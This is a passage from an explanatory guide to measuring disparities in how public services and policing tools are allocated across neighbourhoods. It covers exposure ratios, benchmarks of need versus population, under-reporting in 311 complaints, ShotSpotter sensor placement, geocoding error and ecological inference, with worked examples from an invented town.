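A ratio becomes unstable when the rate in its denominator is close to zero. Suppose Linden's algorithm also schedules a rare and expensive job, such as replacing a sewer, and sends two crews to neighbourhood 1 and one to neighbourhood 2. The exposure ratio is 3.5, but it would have been 1.3 if one of neighbourhood 1's crews had gone to neighbourhood 4.

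When a group is small, a single decision can change its disparity ratio substantially. In *Auditing Discriminatory Patterns in Mortgage Lending Through Association Rules and Fair Binning*, Rathod, Chande and Nagda (2026) sorted about 100,000 Chicago-area applications into five clusters with similar finances. Within each cluster, they divided every racial group's approval rate by that of White applicants. Their most extreme ratio was 0.25, for Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander applicants in the cluster with the heaviest debts. Lenders approved two of these 34 applicants, and one more approval would have raised the ratio to 0.38.

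Their figures for Black applicants rest on far larger numbers and show a different problem, which is that approval and refusal rates can rank disparities differently. In the heavy-debt cluster, lenders refused 84.9% of Black applicants and 76.8% of White ones. In a cluster of people borrowing a small part of their home's value, they refused 44.8% of Black applicants and 20.3% of White ones. The ratio of approval rates is 0.65 in the first cluster and 0.69 in the second, so the first looks slightly worse. But the second is much worse by the ratio of refusal rates, which is 1.11 in the first and 2.20 in the second, and by the gap in percentage points, which is 8 in the first and 24 in the second. An auditor of internet service faces the same choice between counting homes with fibre and homes without. If 95% of one group and 90% of another have fibre, the ratio is 1.06, but the second group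 is twice as likely to go without.

Differences have the opposite weakness, because they don't show how large a gap is relative to the average. A gap of two visits per 1,000 is small if the average is 200 and very large if the average is three. Houweling, Kunst and colleagues (2007), in *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities*, found in data from 43 countries that the values both relative and absolute measures can take depend on the overall level of the outcome.

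The choice between absolute and relative gaps matters most when an auditor compares one year with another. Californians' average exposure to particles from road vehicles fell by about 65% between 2000 and 2019. The absolute gap between Hispanic residents and the state average roughly halved, from 0.4 to 0.2 micrograms per cubic metre, but the relative gap rose from 12.0% to 13.9%. Koolik and colleagues caution that this rise is too small to distinguish from no change. Bekbulat, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *PM2.5 air pollution inequities in the US by sector and state*, found a similar pattern across the country. For industrial pollution in the median state, the absolute gap between Black residents and the whole population shrank from 0.14 to 0.11 micrograms per cubic metre, while the relative gap stayed at about 12%.

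Whether that counts as progress depends on the harm. Bekbulat and colleagues point out that differences in health risk depend on the absolute gap in exposure, so a smaller gap means fewer extra deaths. A resident who wants to know whether the state still treats some people worse will care more about the unchanged 12%. According to *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends*, studies that present only one of the two measures could bias readers' judgments of progress. The simplest remedy is to publish both groups' exposure rates, so that anyone can calculate the ratio and the difference.

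### Compared with whom?

The comparisons so far have been between group A and group B. Koolik and colleagues compared each group with the whole population, which includes the group itself. In Linden, that lowers group A's ratio from 1.73 to 1.34 (46.9 ÷ 35). In California, the Hispanic exposure rate was 13.9% above the state average but 35% above the white rate.

Comparing a group's exposure rate with the whole population's makes a disparity look smaller the larger the group is. If group A had 1.73 times group B's exposure rate, its ratio to the city's average would be 1.04 if it made up 90% of the city and 1.61 if it made up 10%. Auditors who used this comparison across many cities could conclude that mostly Black cities were the fairest when only the group's share of the population differed.

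Other studies compare different groups. *The diverging role of increasing wildfire smoke to ambient PM2.5 exposure disparity* compares each group with everyone outside it. *Physics‐Based Spatial Oversampling of TROPOMI NO2 Observations to US Neighborhoods*, a study of nitrogen dioxide in about 900 metropolitan areas, compares each group with white residents. *A hyperlocal hybrid data fusion near-road PM2.5 and NO2 annual risk* puts all non-white residents into one group and finds that they were exposed to 11% more fine particles and 39% more nitrogen dioxide than white residents.

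Merging groups in this way can conceal large differences between them. Suppose Linden's group B is really two groups, C and D. Group C has 180, 300, 100 and 20 members in the four neighbourhoods, and group D has 20, 200, 700 and 880. Their exposure rates are 43.3 and 21.7. Group C's rate is nearly as high as group A's, so the shortfall that seemed to affect all of group B falls almost entirely on group D. Group A's rate is 2.16 times group D's, and group C's is 2.0 times group D's.

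Merging can also hide a disparity. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited candidate shortlisting at Barcelona's public employment agency, using the best-treated group as the reference. Men and women had statistically indistinguishable results overall, but among candidates aged 46 to 55, women's selection rate was 0.77 times the reference. The agency shortlisted non-binary candidates at 0.295 times the men's rate, though that figure rests on only 285 of about 497,000 records.

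### Several groups in one number

An auditor comparing five or six groups may want a single figure, and the obvious one is the highest exposure rate divided by the lowest. In Linden, this is 2.16 across groups A, C and D. However, it ignores the groups in between. *Sum of Group Error Differences* (2024) gives the example of two face-recognition systems whose error rates for four groups are in the ratios 1:1:2:2 and 1:2:2:2. Measures based only on the highest and lowest rates give both systems the same score, although the second disadvantages three groups instead of two.

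Tiny groups can also distort the highest-to-lowest ratio. If ten of group D's residents in neighbourhood 4 belonged to a separate group E, with no members elsewhere, group E's exposure rate would be 10 and the ratio would jump from 2.16 to 4.69, even though the allocation was the same. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), a comparison of face-verification systems, includes a steadier measure, which divides the highest rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. In Linden, adding group E would raise this measure from 1.33 to 1.82, so it is less sensitive to tiny groups but still affected by them.

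A minimum group size helps more. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested a standard correction for unequal predictions on several datasets. In 5 of the 14 most unequal cases, the correction did not narrow the gap between the most and least favoured groups. All five results reversed when Narla either set a minimum group size or fitted the correction on separate data. For the ratio, Narla avoided the problem by naming the two groups in advance, which also stops an auditor from choosing the pair with the most striking ratio afterwards.

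### Searching the map without fixed boundaries

All these measures depend on how the neighbourhood boundaries are drawn. If Linden's planners merged neighbourhood 1 with 4 and neighbourhood 2 with 3, each half of the town would have 2,000 people and 70 visits. Every resident would live in an area with 35 visits per 1,000 people, so the exposure ratio would be 1.0. Merging 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 would give a ratio of 1.54. Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem. An agency could exploit it by drawing boundaries that hide a disparity.

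*Auditing for Spatial Fairness* (Sacharidis, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with the spatial scan, a method epidemiologists use to find disease clusters. The auditor covers the map with many overlapping regions of different sizes and checks whether the outcomes inside each one differ from those outside.

Take a region with n people, of whom k got the outcome, and suppose that j of the m people outside it did. If the system is fair, everyone has the same chance, c = (k + j) ÷ (n + m). If it is not, the chance is a = k ÷ n inside and b = j ÷ m outside. The probability of the observed outcomes is then:

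- with one rate everywhere, cᵏ⁺ʲ(1 − c)ⁿ⁺ᵐ⁻ᵏ⁻ʲ
- with two rates, aᵏ(1 − a)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × bʲ(1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ

The second divided by the first is the likelihood ratio. It is large when a region's rate is unusual and the region contains enough people for the difference to be convincing. If every visit in Linden went to a different resident, the logarithm of the ratio would be 11.0 for neighbourhood 1 and 15.7 for neighbourhood 4. The scan would therefore rank neighbourhood 4, which has too few visits, first.

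Among thousands of regions, some will look unusual by chance. The auditor therefore simulates, say, 999 fair towns, in which each resident has the same 3.5% chance of a visit, and records the largest likelihood ratio in each. If the real town's largest ratio is the third largest of the 1,000, the p-value is 0.003. A low p-value is evidence against fairness. The auditor searches every simulated town the same way, so the test accounts for the number of regions searched.

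Sacharidis and colleagues applied the scan to 206,418 mortgage applications to Bank of America in 2021, of which the bank approved 62%. They first divided the country into a grid of 100 by 50 cells, and 59 cells differed significantly from the rest. The most significant difference favoured applicants in northern California, where the bank approved 84% of almost 8,000 applications. They then scanned 2,000 squares between roughly 10 and 200 kilometres wide. The scan flagged 700, which they reduced to 28 that did not overlap.

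An earlier method, which measured how much approval rates varied between grid cells, did far worse. The cell it ranked as most suspicious was in Iowa and had five applications, all refused, which can easily happen by chance. The method also rated an artificial dataset with random outcomes as less fair than one in which the left half of the map had twice as many approvals as the right.

The scan doesn't use race or income, so the auditor still has to find out who lives in the flagged regions. A later version compares pairs of regions that are alike in legitimate respects but differ in their residents' protected traits. Lettich, Nascimento and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* that this version needs expert judgment about what makes two regions alike. They say someone could still defeat it by redrawing boundaries to dilute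 an affected area with its neighbours. They also say neither version comes with principled guidance on how fine the grid should be.

A bigger difficulty is the assumption that a fair system gives everyone the same chance everywhere. In *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026) simulated cities in which outcomes clustered for legitimate reasons, such as local labour markets. When their audit method did not allow for this clustering, it flagged 15.9% of fair systems, about three times the intended 5%. The scan relies on the same assumption. Mortgage approvals depend on income and debt, which vary by region, so the scan could flag regions even if a bank judged every applicant by the same rules.

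## Should an allocation be compared with population or with need?

The disparity measures described so far treat an allocation as fair when every group gets the same amount per resident. That makes sense for a service that everyone needs about equally, such as home internet. It makes less sense for repairs, because some streets have more potholes than others. An auditor can instead check whether each group gets the same number of repairs per pothole, or patrols per crime. PredPol's chief executive relied on this reasoning when he defended the software's predictions.

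An auditor compares an allocation with a benchmark, such as population or need. Critics of using need argue that nobody has a count of it. Cities do have counts of complaints, emergency calls and crime reports, but these depend on who complains and on where police are already looking.

### One allocation, three answers

In Linden, the invented town with four neighbourhoods, group A's exposure rate was 1.73 times group B's. Suppose residents made 280 repair requests that year, but people in neighbourhoods 1 and 2 did not report everything that broke.

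| Neighbourhood | Repair visits | Recorded requests | Share of problems that residents report | Actual problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 120 | 50% | 240 |
| 2 | 40 | 80 | 80% | 100 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 100% | 60 |
| 4 | 10 | 20 | 100% | 20 |

Every neighbourhood got one visit for every two requests, so the ratio of group A's visits per request to group B's is 1.00. To compare visits with actual problems, the auditor can apply the exposure formula to the problems. Group A is exposed to 160 problems per 1,000 people and group B to 68. Group A therefore gets 0.29 visits per problem and group B gets 0.40, a ratio of 0.74. The same 140 visits favour group A relative to population, neither group relative to requests, and group B relative to actual problems.

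The last two figures have a simple relationship:

ratio per problem = ratio per request × (group A's reporting rate ÷ group B's reporting rate)

Group A's reporting rate in Linden is 59% and group B's is 79%, a ratio of about 0.74. This assumes that both groups within a neighbourhood have the same problems and report them equally often. If an audit finds that group A gets 1.2 times as many visits per request as group B, the advantage in visits per problem disappears once group A's reporting rate falls to 83% of group B's. The correction can also go the other way. If the reporting shares in the four neighbourhoods were 100%, 100%, 80% and 50%, group A would get 1.19 times as many visits per problem as group B.

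Even a perfect count of need would not settle every dispute. Suppose patrols follow crime exactly, so that the ratio of patrols per crime is 1.00. A resident of a high-crime neighbourhood who has never broken the law will still meet more officers, and may face more stops, than a similar person elsewhere. The per-crime ratio leaves out this burden. It is the better guide to whether a police department followed crime, while the per-resident ratio better reflects how patrols affected the people living there.

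### What duplicate complaints reveal

It seems impossible to estimate a reporting rate, because nobody has a list of the potholes that nobody reported. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, call this the benchmark problem: a neighbourhood with few complaints may have few problems or quiet residents. Their solution relies on several people often reporting the same fallen tree to New York's 311 line. The first report proves that the problem exists, and the reports that follow show how quickly people there report things:

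reports per day = duplicate reports ÷ days between the first report and the city's inspection

If people report independently and at a steady rate, the average wait for the first report is one divided by the reporting rate. Suppose ten potholes in Linden's neighbourhood 1 each stay open for 20 days after the first report and attract ten duplicate reports in total. The rate is then ten reports in 200 pothole-days, or 0.05 a day, so the average pothole there waits 20 days for its first report. If an unreported pothole lasts two weeks before a shopkeeper fills it in, the chance that someone reports it in time is 1 − e^(−0.05 × 14), or 50%. With 100 duplicates over the same 200 pothole-days, the average wait would be two days and the chance would be 99.9%. An auditor can estimate the delay from duplicates, but estimating the share of problems that go unreported also requires an assumption about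 how long they last.

Liu and colleagues applied the method to 223,416 requests about street trees that the city's parks department received between mid-2017 and mid-2020. The department identifies duplicates only among requests it has inspected, and after cleaning the data they had 81,638 incidents. Their model adjusted for the type of complaint and for the tree's size, condition and risk score. It also allowed for problems that would only ever attract one report, such as a personal request for pruning, which they estimated at about two thirds of the total. These are the average delays for a tree of average size:

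| Problem | Manhattan | Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard, high risk score | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage to a tree | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Roots, sewer or pavement | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

Reporting was also faster where more residents were white, had degrees or had high incomes. A one-standard-deviation increase in a census tract's white share was associated with a reporting rate about 6% higher. The same increase was associated with a rate about 4% lower for the Black share and 3% higher for the Hispanic share. These differences are small compared with the threefold difference between downtown Manhattan and Queens, so an auditor who corrected only for race would miss most of the variation.

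The number of complaints was a poor guide to how readily people complained. If anything, reporting was slightly slower in tracts with more recorded incidents per tree. An auditor who assumed that tracts had similar problems and differed only in how readily residents complained would have corrected the figures in the wrong direction.

Liu and colleagues tested the estimates using Tropical Storm Isaias, which hit New York on 4 August 2020, because most of the damage happened at a known time. The parks department received 15,266 requests that day instead of the usual 200 or so. The researchers sorted the damaged trees into 30 groups by predicted delay, and the groups' average predicted and actual delays had a correlation of 0.88. For single incidents the correlation was only 0.20. The lower figure is unsurprising, because chance affects how soon someone passes a particular tree, but it means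 the method is much better at comparing neighbourhoods than at deciding which tree to visit first.

Reporting delays matter because the city responds to reports. The city resolved the most dangerous tree problems within 2 days in Manhattan and 14 days in Queens, counting from the estimated time the problem arose. An audit that counted from the first report would miss part of that gap. It would capture more of the delay in the Bronx, where residents reported problems quickly but the city was slow to fix them.

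In Chicago, Liu and colleagues used 949,352 requests about roads and water. As in New York, dense areas reported problems faster and areas with a larger share of Black residents reported them more slowly, but some other demographic patterns differed. It is therefore risky to apply reporting rates estimated in one city to another.

The method works only for problems that several strangers can see. It doesn't work for a broken boiler, because the people in a building are likely to talk to each other before anyone complains. Heating and hot water faults make up 35.9% of New York's 311 complaints, and most of the city's building inspections follow a complaint, so an unreported fault is less likely to get fixed. *Estimating Reporting Bias in 311 Complaint Data* (Boxer, Hong and colleagues, 2025) develops separate methods to estimate under-reporting of these faults.

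### Other ways to estimate what people did not report

Floods spread, so an area with no reports that is surrounded by flooded ones has probably flooded too. Agostini, Pierson and Garg (2024), in *A Bayesian Spatial Model To Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing*, used this to estimate which New York census tracts had flooded without anyone reporting it. Only 177 of 2,221 tracts reported a street flood in the first four hours or so of Hurricane Ida in 2021. Combining data from three storms, they estimated that the average reporting rate for white residents was 24% higher than for Black residents, 18% higher than for Hispanic residents and 12% higher than for Asian residents. By the formula above, a city that sent equal numbers of crews per report would send Black residents about 0.81 times as many crews per flood as white residents (1 ÷ 1.24).

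These gaps are less certain than they appear from the figures. Agostini and colleagues had no record of actual floods, so they tested their model on how well it predicted later reports. A version that let reporting rates vary with residents' demographics ranked the tracts no better than one with a single rate for everyone (0.680 against 0.682, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), although its typical error was slightly smaller. The estimated gaps therefore depend mostly on the model's assumptions about how floods spread.

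Their test of fairness also used population as the benchmark. They simulated inspections of 100 tracts that had not reported a flood, and judged the allocation more equitable because the residents it reached were demographically closer to the residents of all such tracts. But storm water collects in low-lying streets, whoever lives there. If mostly white residents live on those streets, an allocation that is fair by need would send most inspectors to white residents.

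Inspections that the city schedules regardless of complaints are a more direct check. *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks*, by Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues, combined 9.6 million complaints to 311 between 2021 and 2023 with 1.04 million inspection ratings of streets, parks, rats, food businesses and consumer complaints. It excluded inspections triggered by complaints. The correlation between complaints and ratings was 0.018, so complaints were almost no help in predicting where conditions were bad, except in the case of rats. The predictions of a model trained on both sources had a correlation of 0.53 with the ratings.

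Balachandar and colleagues found that, among neighbourhoods with the same inspection rating, residents of richer, whiter and denser ones complained more, which agrees with the tree study. Both studies also found more reporting where more people rented, whereas Agostini and colleagues found more flood reports where more people owned their homes. Reporting habits may depend on the problem, so an auditor should be wary of applying an estimate for trees to floods, and even more wary of applying it to crime.

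An auditor without the time or data for such models can still look for a regular inspection that covers every street. New York rates each street about once a year, so an auditor could compare road repairs with those ratings without using complaint data.

### Arrests per crime

Comparing enforcement with crime can reverse the PredPol audit's finding. Suppose two neighbourhoods have 1,000 residents each. The poor one has 100 crimes and 20 arrests, and the rich one has 20 crimes and 6 arrests. The poor neighbourhood has 3.3 times as many arrests per resident but only two-thirds as many per crime. Its residents could fairly complain both of too many arrests and of too little help when someone robs them.

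In 2022 a team at the University of Chicago reported a pattern of this kind, using a model that predicts crime in small squares of a city, about 1,000 feet across in Chicago, from past crimes there and elsewhere. When the researchers raised the crime rate in the model by up to 10%, it predicted more arrests in Chicago's wealthier neighbourhoods and fewer in its poorer ones. They attributed this to police under pressure moving towards wealthy areas and leaving the others short of officers.

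They also looked for the same pattern in Chicago's raw records, without the model. Crime rises in summer, and between 2014 and 2017 the percentage rise was similar in rich and poor neighbourhoods. Relative to the city's average, arrests per crime rose in the rich areas and fell in the others. This is better evidence than the simulation because it depends on fewer assumptions, but the mix of crimes may change with the season. For example, if shoplifting grows in wealthy shopping districts in summer, arrests per crime would rise there even if police had not moved, because shop staff often catch the thief.

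The study covers eight cities, but its claim that poorer areas get less enforcement per crime has direct support only in Chicago, the one city whose data included arrests. For Atlanta, Austin, Detroit, Los Angeles, Philadelphia, Portland and San Francisco, the researchers used the number of crimes that the model expected after the simulated rise. That number fell more in poorer areas, which they took to mean that police had left and so recorded fewer crimes. This evidence is indirect, because a fall in recorded crime could also reflect a fall in crime itself.

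The researchers tried to limit bias in their benchmark by leaving out drug offences and using crimes such as homicide, assault and burglary, which they thought were less likely to go unreported. They accepted that some bias almost certainly remained. They had no data on where officers were. They also warned against using the results to justify heavier policing of Black and Latino neighbourhoods.

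### Where the gunshot sensors went

The dispute over benchmarks is sharpest for ShotSpotter's gunshot sensors. Their exact locations are not public, but in early 2024 someone leaked them to the magazine WIRED, where Dhruv Mehrotra and Joey Scott analysed them. Jannene, a reporter for Urban Milwaukee, puts the number of sensors at 25,580. In US block groups with at least one sensor, nearly 70% of residents were Black or Latino, according to the American Community Survey, and nearly three quarters of these block groups had a non-white majority. Jannene reports that no sensor in Milwaukee was in a majority-white neighbourhood.

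Gwidt, of the American Civil Liberties Union of Wisconsin, wrote that the leak confirmed that police use the technology disproportionately in communities of colour. According to Campaign Zero's *ShotSpotter disproportionately impacts Black and Native communities in Minneapolis*, a senior company official told WIRED he was "willing to accept" that the figures were true. Axios' *Cleveland's mapped ShotSpotter sensors were from pilot before citywide expansion* (2024) reports his defence that the company had consulted police departments and placed the sensors according to the prevalence of gun violence. A company spokesperson similarly told the Investigative Reporting Workshop that police in Washington, D.C., choose the sites, in the areas with the most gun violence, and that the deployment is "without bias".

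An auditor needs a baseline to measure disparity from the 70% figure. If the cities that bought ShotSpotter were 50% Black or Latino overall, the over-representation ratio would be 1.4, and if they were 65%, it would be 1.08. The relevant population is that of the customer cities, since comparing the figure with the whole country would mix which cities bought the product with where they put it.

Comparing an allocation with need can give a different result from comparing it with population. VerBruggen (2025), in *Thinking Through the ShotSpotter Debate*, a report for the conservative Manhattan Institute, notes that between 2018 and 2023 Black Americans died in gun homicides at a rate of 25.2 per 100,000 a year, 13 times the white rate. The rate for Hispanic Americans was 4.7. In a city that was 30% Black, 20% Latino and 50% white, these rates would make about 90% of the victims Black or Latino.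 If 70% of the residents near sensors were Black or Latino, that would be 1.4 times their share of the population but 0.78 times their share of the deaths. The comparison is rough, since national rates may not hold in any one city, but it shows that the leaked figure is compatible with placement by gun violence.

VerBruggen also obtained a censored version of the leaked data and mapped it against shootings from 2014 to 2022 in Chicago, New York and Miami, the three cities with the most sensors. The sensors closely matched the locations of the shootings, and both overlapped with the areas where many Black residents lived. He compared the maps by eye and called the method illustrative, partly because a sensor can cover homes in a neighbouring block group. New York's comptroller, who was otherwise critical of ShotSpotter, found that the city's sensors were generally in the areas with the most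 confirmed shootings, though precincts with more shootings did not always get them first.

These findings support the company's account but do not rule out a racial influence. If shootings and Black residents are concentrated in the same places, placing sensors according to either will produce much the same map. Comparing areas of one city that have similar numbers of shootings but different racial makeups can help separate the two explanations. If the mostly Black areas have sensors more often, need cannot explain the gap. VerBruggen left such statistical tests to future research.

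The choice of shooting data would also affect such a test, because the sensors create some of the records. VerBruggen cites a 2016 study which found that only 12% of gunfire incidents led to a 911 call reporting gunshots, and SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* also says that most gunfire never reaches 911. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation* found that in a pilot area in Durham, North Carolina, sensors alone supplied 54% of gunshot notifications, callers alone 28% and both together 15%. Police therefore had more than twice as many notifications as callers would have given them, and if an auditor used those records to measure need, an area with sensors would look more than twice as violent as an identical area without them. If the auditor counted only gunshots that police confirmed,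 the area with sensors would look about 1.35 times as violent, because callers had reported 74% of those.

Serious shootings are a much more reliable benchmark because people nearly always report them. In Durham, 911 callers reported 50 of 52 serious incidents, while the sensors detected 26. VerBruggen found that Chicago police had over 33,000 alerts between January and September 2024, and only about a quarter had a matching 911 call. But of the 160 cases where officers gave aid to a gunshot victim, only eight had no matching call. Serious shootings are rare, though, so a block group's count can change a lot by chance. An auditor may have to combine several years of data from before the sensors were installed, or use larger areas.

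A leaked map can also be out of date. The sensors it showed in Cleveland were all in one police district, in neighbourhoods that were more than 92% Black. Axios found that they came from a pilot and that the city had since extended the system to all five districts. An audit of the leaked locations would therefore have described the pilot rather than the current system.

The remaining disagreement is over whether a sensor helps the people who live near it. According to SoundThinking, the University of Chicago Crime Lab estimated that the system helped save about 85 gunshot victims a year in Chicago. VerBruggen found good evidence that police reach shootings faster and collect more evidence, but most studies had not found fewer shootings or more solved cases. If the benefit is real, placing sensors according to levels of gun violence gives more help to the neighbourhoods that need it most,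 but otherwise it gives them extra police visits without that benefit.

Cities have reached different conclusions about gunshot detection. Phoenix was keeping its system in December 2026 despite limited data that it works, according to *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech* (Buchanan, 2026). Chicago dropped ShotSpotter in 2024, but more than two years later it was revising a plan to test gunshot detection again, according to CBS News' *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program*. Chicago voters overwhelmingly supported resuming its use in a November 2026 referendum, according to CBS News' *Chicago voters back return of gunshot detection technology*. A citywide vote includes many people who would never live near a sensor, so an auditor deciding whether to count the sensors as a benefit or a burden would learn more from the results in the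 precincts that had them.

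## How are people matched to places, and what is lost?

To calculate repairs per resident or per pothole, an auditor needs both counts for the same area. Repair records usually give an address or coordinates, while census figures come by block group or tract. Joining the two takes several steps, and each can put some repairs or people in the wrong place. Even after a perfect join, the auditor knows only who lives near an allocation, and they may not be the people who received it.

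### From an address to a census area

The first step is geocoding, which turns an address into a point on a map. The software looks up the street in a reference file and uses the house number to estimate where along the street the building stands. The second step is to find the census area that contains the point.

Some addresses cannot be geocoded (converted to map coordinates), and the auditor usually drops them. If failures are more common in some neighbourhoods, dropping these addresses adds a disparity, though it can be tiny. In *Increased Density of Mobile Health Unit Encounters*, a study of mobile clinics in the Detroit area, researchers cleaned up 3.6% of addresses, such as one containing "Gratiot Avnue". Geocoding failed for 2% of visits by Black patients and 3% of visits by others. Dropping those visits would turn a true ratio of 1.00 between Black patients' visits and others' into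 1.01.

Geocoding programs can place addresses wrongly more often than they fail to place them. In *A data pipeline for secure extraction and sharing of social determinants*, Schappe, McElroy and colleagues (2025) ran two programs on 13,262 addresses of transplant patients. The programs put 6.7% of the addresses in different block groups and 4.6% in different tracts, so at least one program was wrong in each of these cases. They disagreed on the block group for 13% of rural addresses and 6.2% of metropolitan ones, but the rate of disagreement did not differ significantly between rich and poor areas. According to *Beyond Usual Geographical Scales of Analysis*, typical errors range from 25 to 614 metres, and one study found that a tenth of rural addresses were placed more than 1.5 kilometres from their true location.

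Random errors of this kind tend to shrink the measured disparity. Suppose two neighbouring block groups have 1,000 residents each and get 60 and 20 repairs, a ratio of 3.0. If the software assigns a tenth of each area's repairs to the other, the counts become 56 and 24, and the ratio falls to 2.3.

Even an accurately located point can be hard to assign to one area. A pothole in the middle of a street between two block groups affects both, but mapping software assigns it to only one. The PredPol auditors assigned each 500-foot box to the block group that contained its centre. In a square block group half a mile wide, about a third of evenly spread boxes would extend into a neighbouring block group. An auditor can reduce this error by splitting each box's count according to how much of the box lies in each block group.

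The map must also use the same boundaries as the census figures. The Census Bureau redraws block groups and tracts every ten years, and the 2018 survey that the PredPol auditors used follows the boundaries drawn for 2010. An auditor who geocoded the same predictions on a current map would match some of them to the wrong residents, or to areas that did not exist in 2018.

### Service boundaries

Many agencies report totals for their own districts, such as police beats, which rarely follow census lines, so the auditor has to estimate how many people live in each district. The simplest method assigns residents in proportion to land area. Suppose a beat gets 20 patrols and covers half the land of a block group with 2,000 residents. This method gives the beat 1,000 residents and a rate of 20 patrols per 1,000. But if most people live in apartment towers in the other half, and census block counts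 show only 400 residents in the beat, the true rate is 50 per 1,000.

Auditors can use block counts to correct the population and its racial make-up but not its income, so when they study income, they have to assume that the people in the towers earn about as much as those in the beat.

The Markup's audit of PredPol used city limits to mark the area each police department covers, but these can be wrong too. The Markup acknowledged that a department might, for example, have a contract to police a transit system outside the city, but thought its findings within city limits would still hold.

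### Who was served?

Even if every record is in the right area, the area's demographics don't show who received a service there. In a block group with 1,000 residents, 800 of them in group A, that group may have received more or less than 80% of the service. Drawing conclusions about individuals from the averages of their area is called the ecological fallacy.

In 1953 the sociologists Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis showed what the totals do prove. If N is the number of residents, A the number in group A and S the number who were served, then:

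- the most members of group A who can have been served is S or A, whichever is smaller
- the fewest is S − (N − A), or zero if that is negative

| Residents served | Group A members served, out of 800 | Others served, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 700 to 800 | 100 to 200 |
| 60 | 0 to 60 | 0 to 60 |

If 900 residents received the service, at least 700 of them were in group A, because at most 200 could have been in the other group. Group A's rate of service would be between 0.88 and 2.0 times the other group's. If only 60 residents received it, all or none of them could have been in group A, so the ratio could be anything.

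*A Unified Theory of Scale* (2026) proposes the width of such an interval as an index of how far area data can mislead. For a rare service, width alone is a poor guide. Group A's rate lies between 87.5% and 100% in the first case and between 0% and 7.5% in the second. The second interval is narrower, yet it leaves open which group did better.

The bounds are most useful where nearly everyone belongs to one group. If 980 of the 1,000 residents were in group A, at least 40 of the 60 people served would also be in group A. Segregation therefore makes it easier to tell which groups received a service, so an auditor has to add assumptions in mixed areas.

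Linden, the invented town with 140 repair visits, shows how much the estimates depend on the assumptions. If each visit went to a different resident, the bounds allow group A to have received anything from none of the visits to all of them. One common method, the neighbourhood model, assumes that everyone in a neighbourhood has the same chance of a visit. It gives 46.9 visits per 1,000 members of group A and 27.1 for group B, which are the exposure rates. Another, ecological regression, assumes that each group has the same rate in every neighbourhood. It fits a straight line to the four neighbourhoods' visit rates, plotted against group A's share of residents, and extends the line to 100% and 0%, giving 73.0 for group A and 9.7 for group B. From the same four totals, the ratio of group A's rate to group B's is therefore 1.7 under the neighbourhood model and 7.6 under ecological regression.

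Weaker assumptions can still narrow the range. *Monotone Ecological Inference* (2025) derives bounds for cases where a researcher knows only the direction of a relationship. Suppose that in each neighbourhood of Linden, group A's visit rate is at least as high as group B's. Group A's true rate across Linden is then at least 46.9 visits per 1,000 and group B's is at most 27.1, so the gap is at least 19.8. Suppose also that neither group's rate is lower in neighbourhoods with a larger share of group A. The regression then cannot understate the gap, so the gap is at most 63.3.

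The auditor cannot confirm either assumption from the visit totals and needs other evidence, such as a sample of visits that records the recipients' race. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) recommends routinely testing how much the answer changes when the assumptions fail.

### Redrawing the map

Merging Linden's neighbourhoods changed the size of its disparity. The same effect, the modifiable areal unit problem, can even reverse a disparity. Take a square of four blocks with 100 residents each:

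| Block | Group A residents | Group B residents | Visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| North-west | 80 | 20 | 6 |
| North-east | 60 | 40 | 12 |
| South-west | 40 | 60 | 2 |
| South-east | 20 | 80 | 4 |

The auditor may have figures for single blocks, or only for two halves of the square:

| Areas used | Visits per 1,000, group A | Visits per 1,000, group B | Exposure ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four blocks | 68 | 52 | 1.31 |
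| North and south halves | 72 | 48 | 1.50 |
| East and west halves | 56 | 64 | 0.88 |

Group A has more members in the north than in the south, and more in the west than in the east. The north gets more visits than the south, but the west gets fewer than the east. An auditor who compared north and south totals would therefore report that group A was better off, while one who compared east and west totals would report that it was worse off, even though the people and visits were the same.

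Lettich and colleagues give a similar example for a classifier, in which 90% of the people in one small area got the negative outcome. When they divided the map in half, the rate in the half containing that area was only about 57%, close to the overall rate. Dividing the map into four strips revealed the problem only when the strips ran in one direction. Auditors therefore often repeat the analysis with several grids.

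The PredPol auditors did a limited check of this kind. They had block counts only from 2010, so they looked for block groups whose Black, Latino and White populations had changed by no more than 20% between then and 2018. They found 154 in 24 jurisdictions, of which 135 had received predictions. In 66% of these, the block with the most predictions had a higher percentage of Black or Latino residents than the median block. The figure was 78% among 46 stable block groups where most residents were White, so predictions that seemed to target a White area had often targeted the part of it where more Black and Latino people lived.

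The strength of this evidence depends on how the auditors counted, which the description of their method leaves unclear. If they added Black and Latino residents together, predictions unrelated to race would give about 50%, so a result of 66% would be very unlikely by chance and would suggest that the main analysis understated the disparity. If they counted any block that was above the median for either group, chance alone could give about 75%, and 66% would not be evidence of targeting. The check also covers few places, with far fewer block groups than Los Angeles.

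### Simulated residents

An auditor measuring how far people live from a service can avoid some boundary problems by simulating the people. In *PopSim*, Nguyen, Shahbazi and Asudeh (2023) pick a census block at random, giving more populous blocks a higher chance. They then draw a race according to the block's 2020 census counts and place the simulated person at a random point in the block. Repeating this gave them about 12.8 million simulated residents of Illinois. For Chicago, they measured the straight-line distance from each simulated person to the nearest school, hospital, bus stop, train station and bike-share station.

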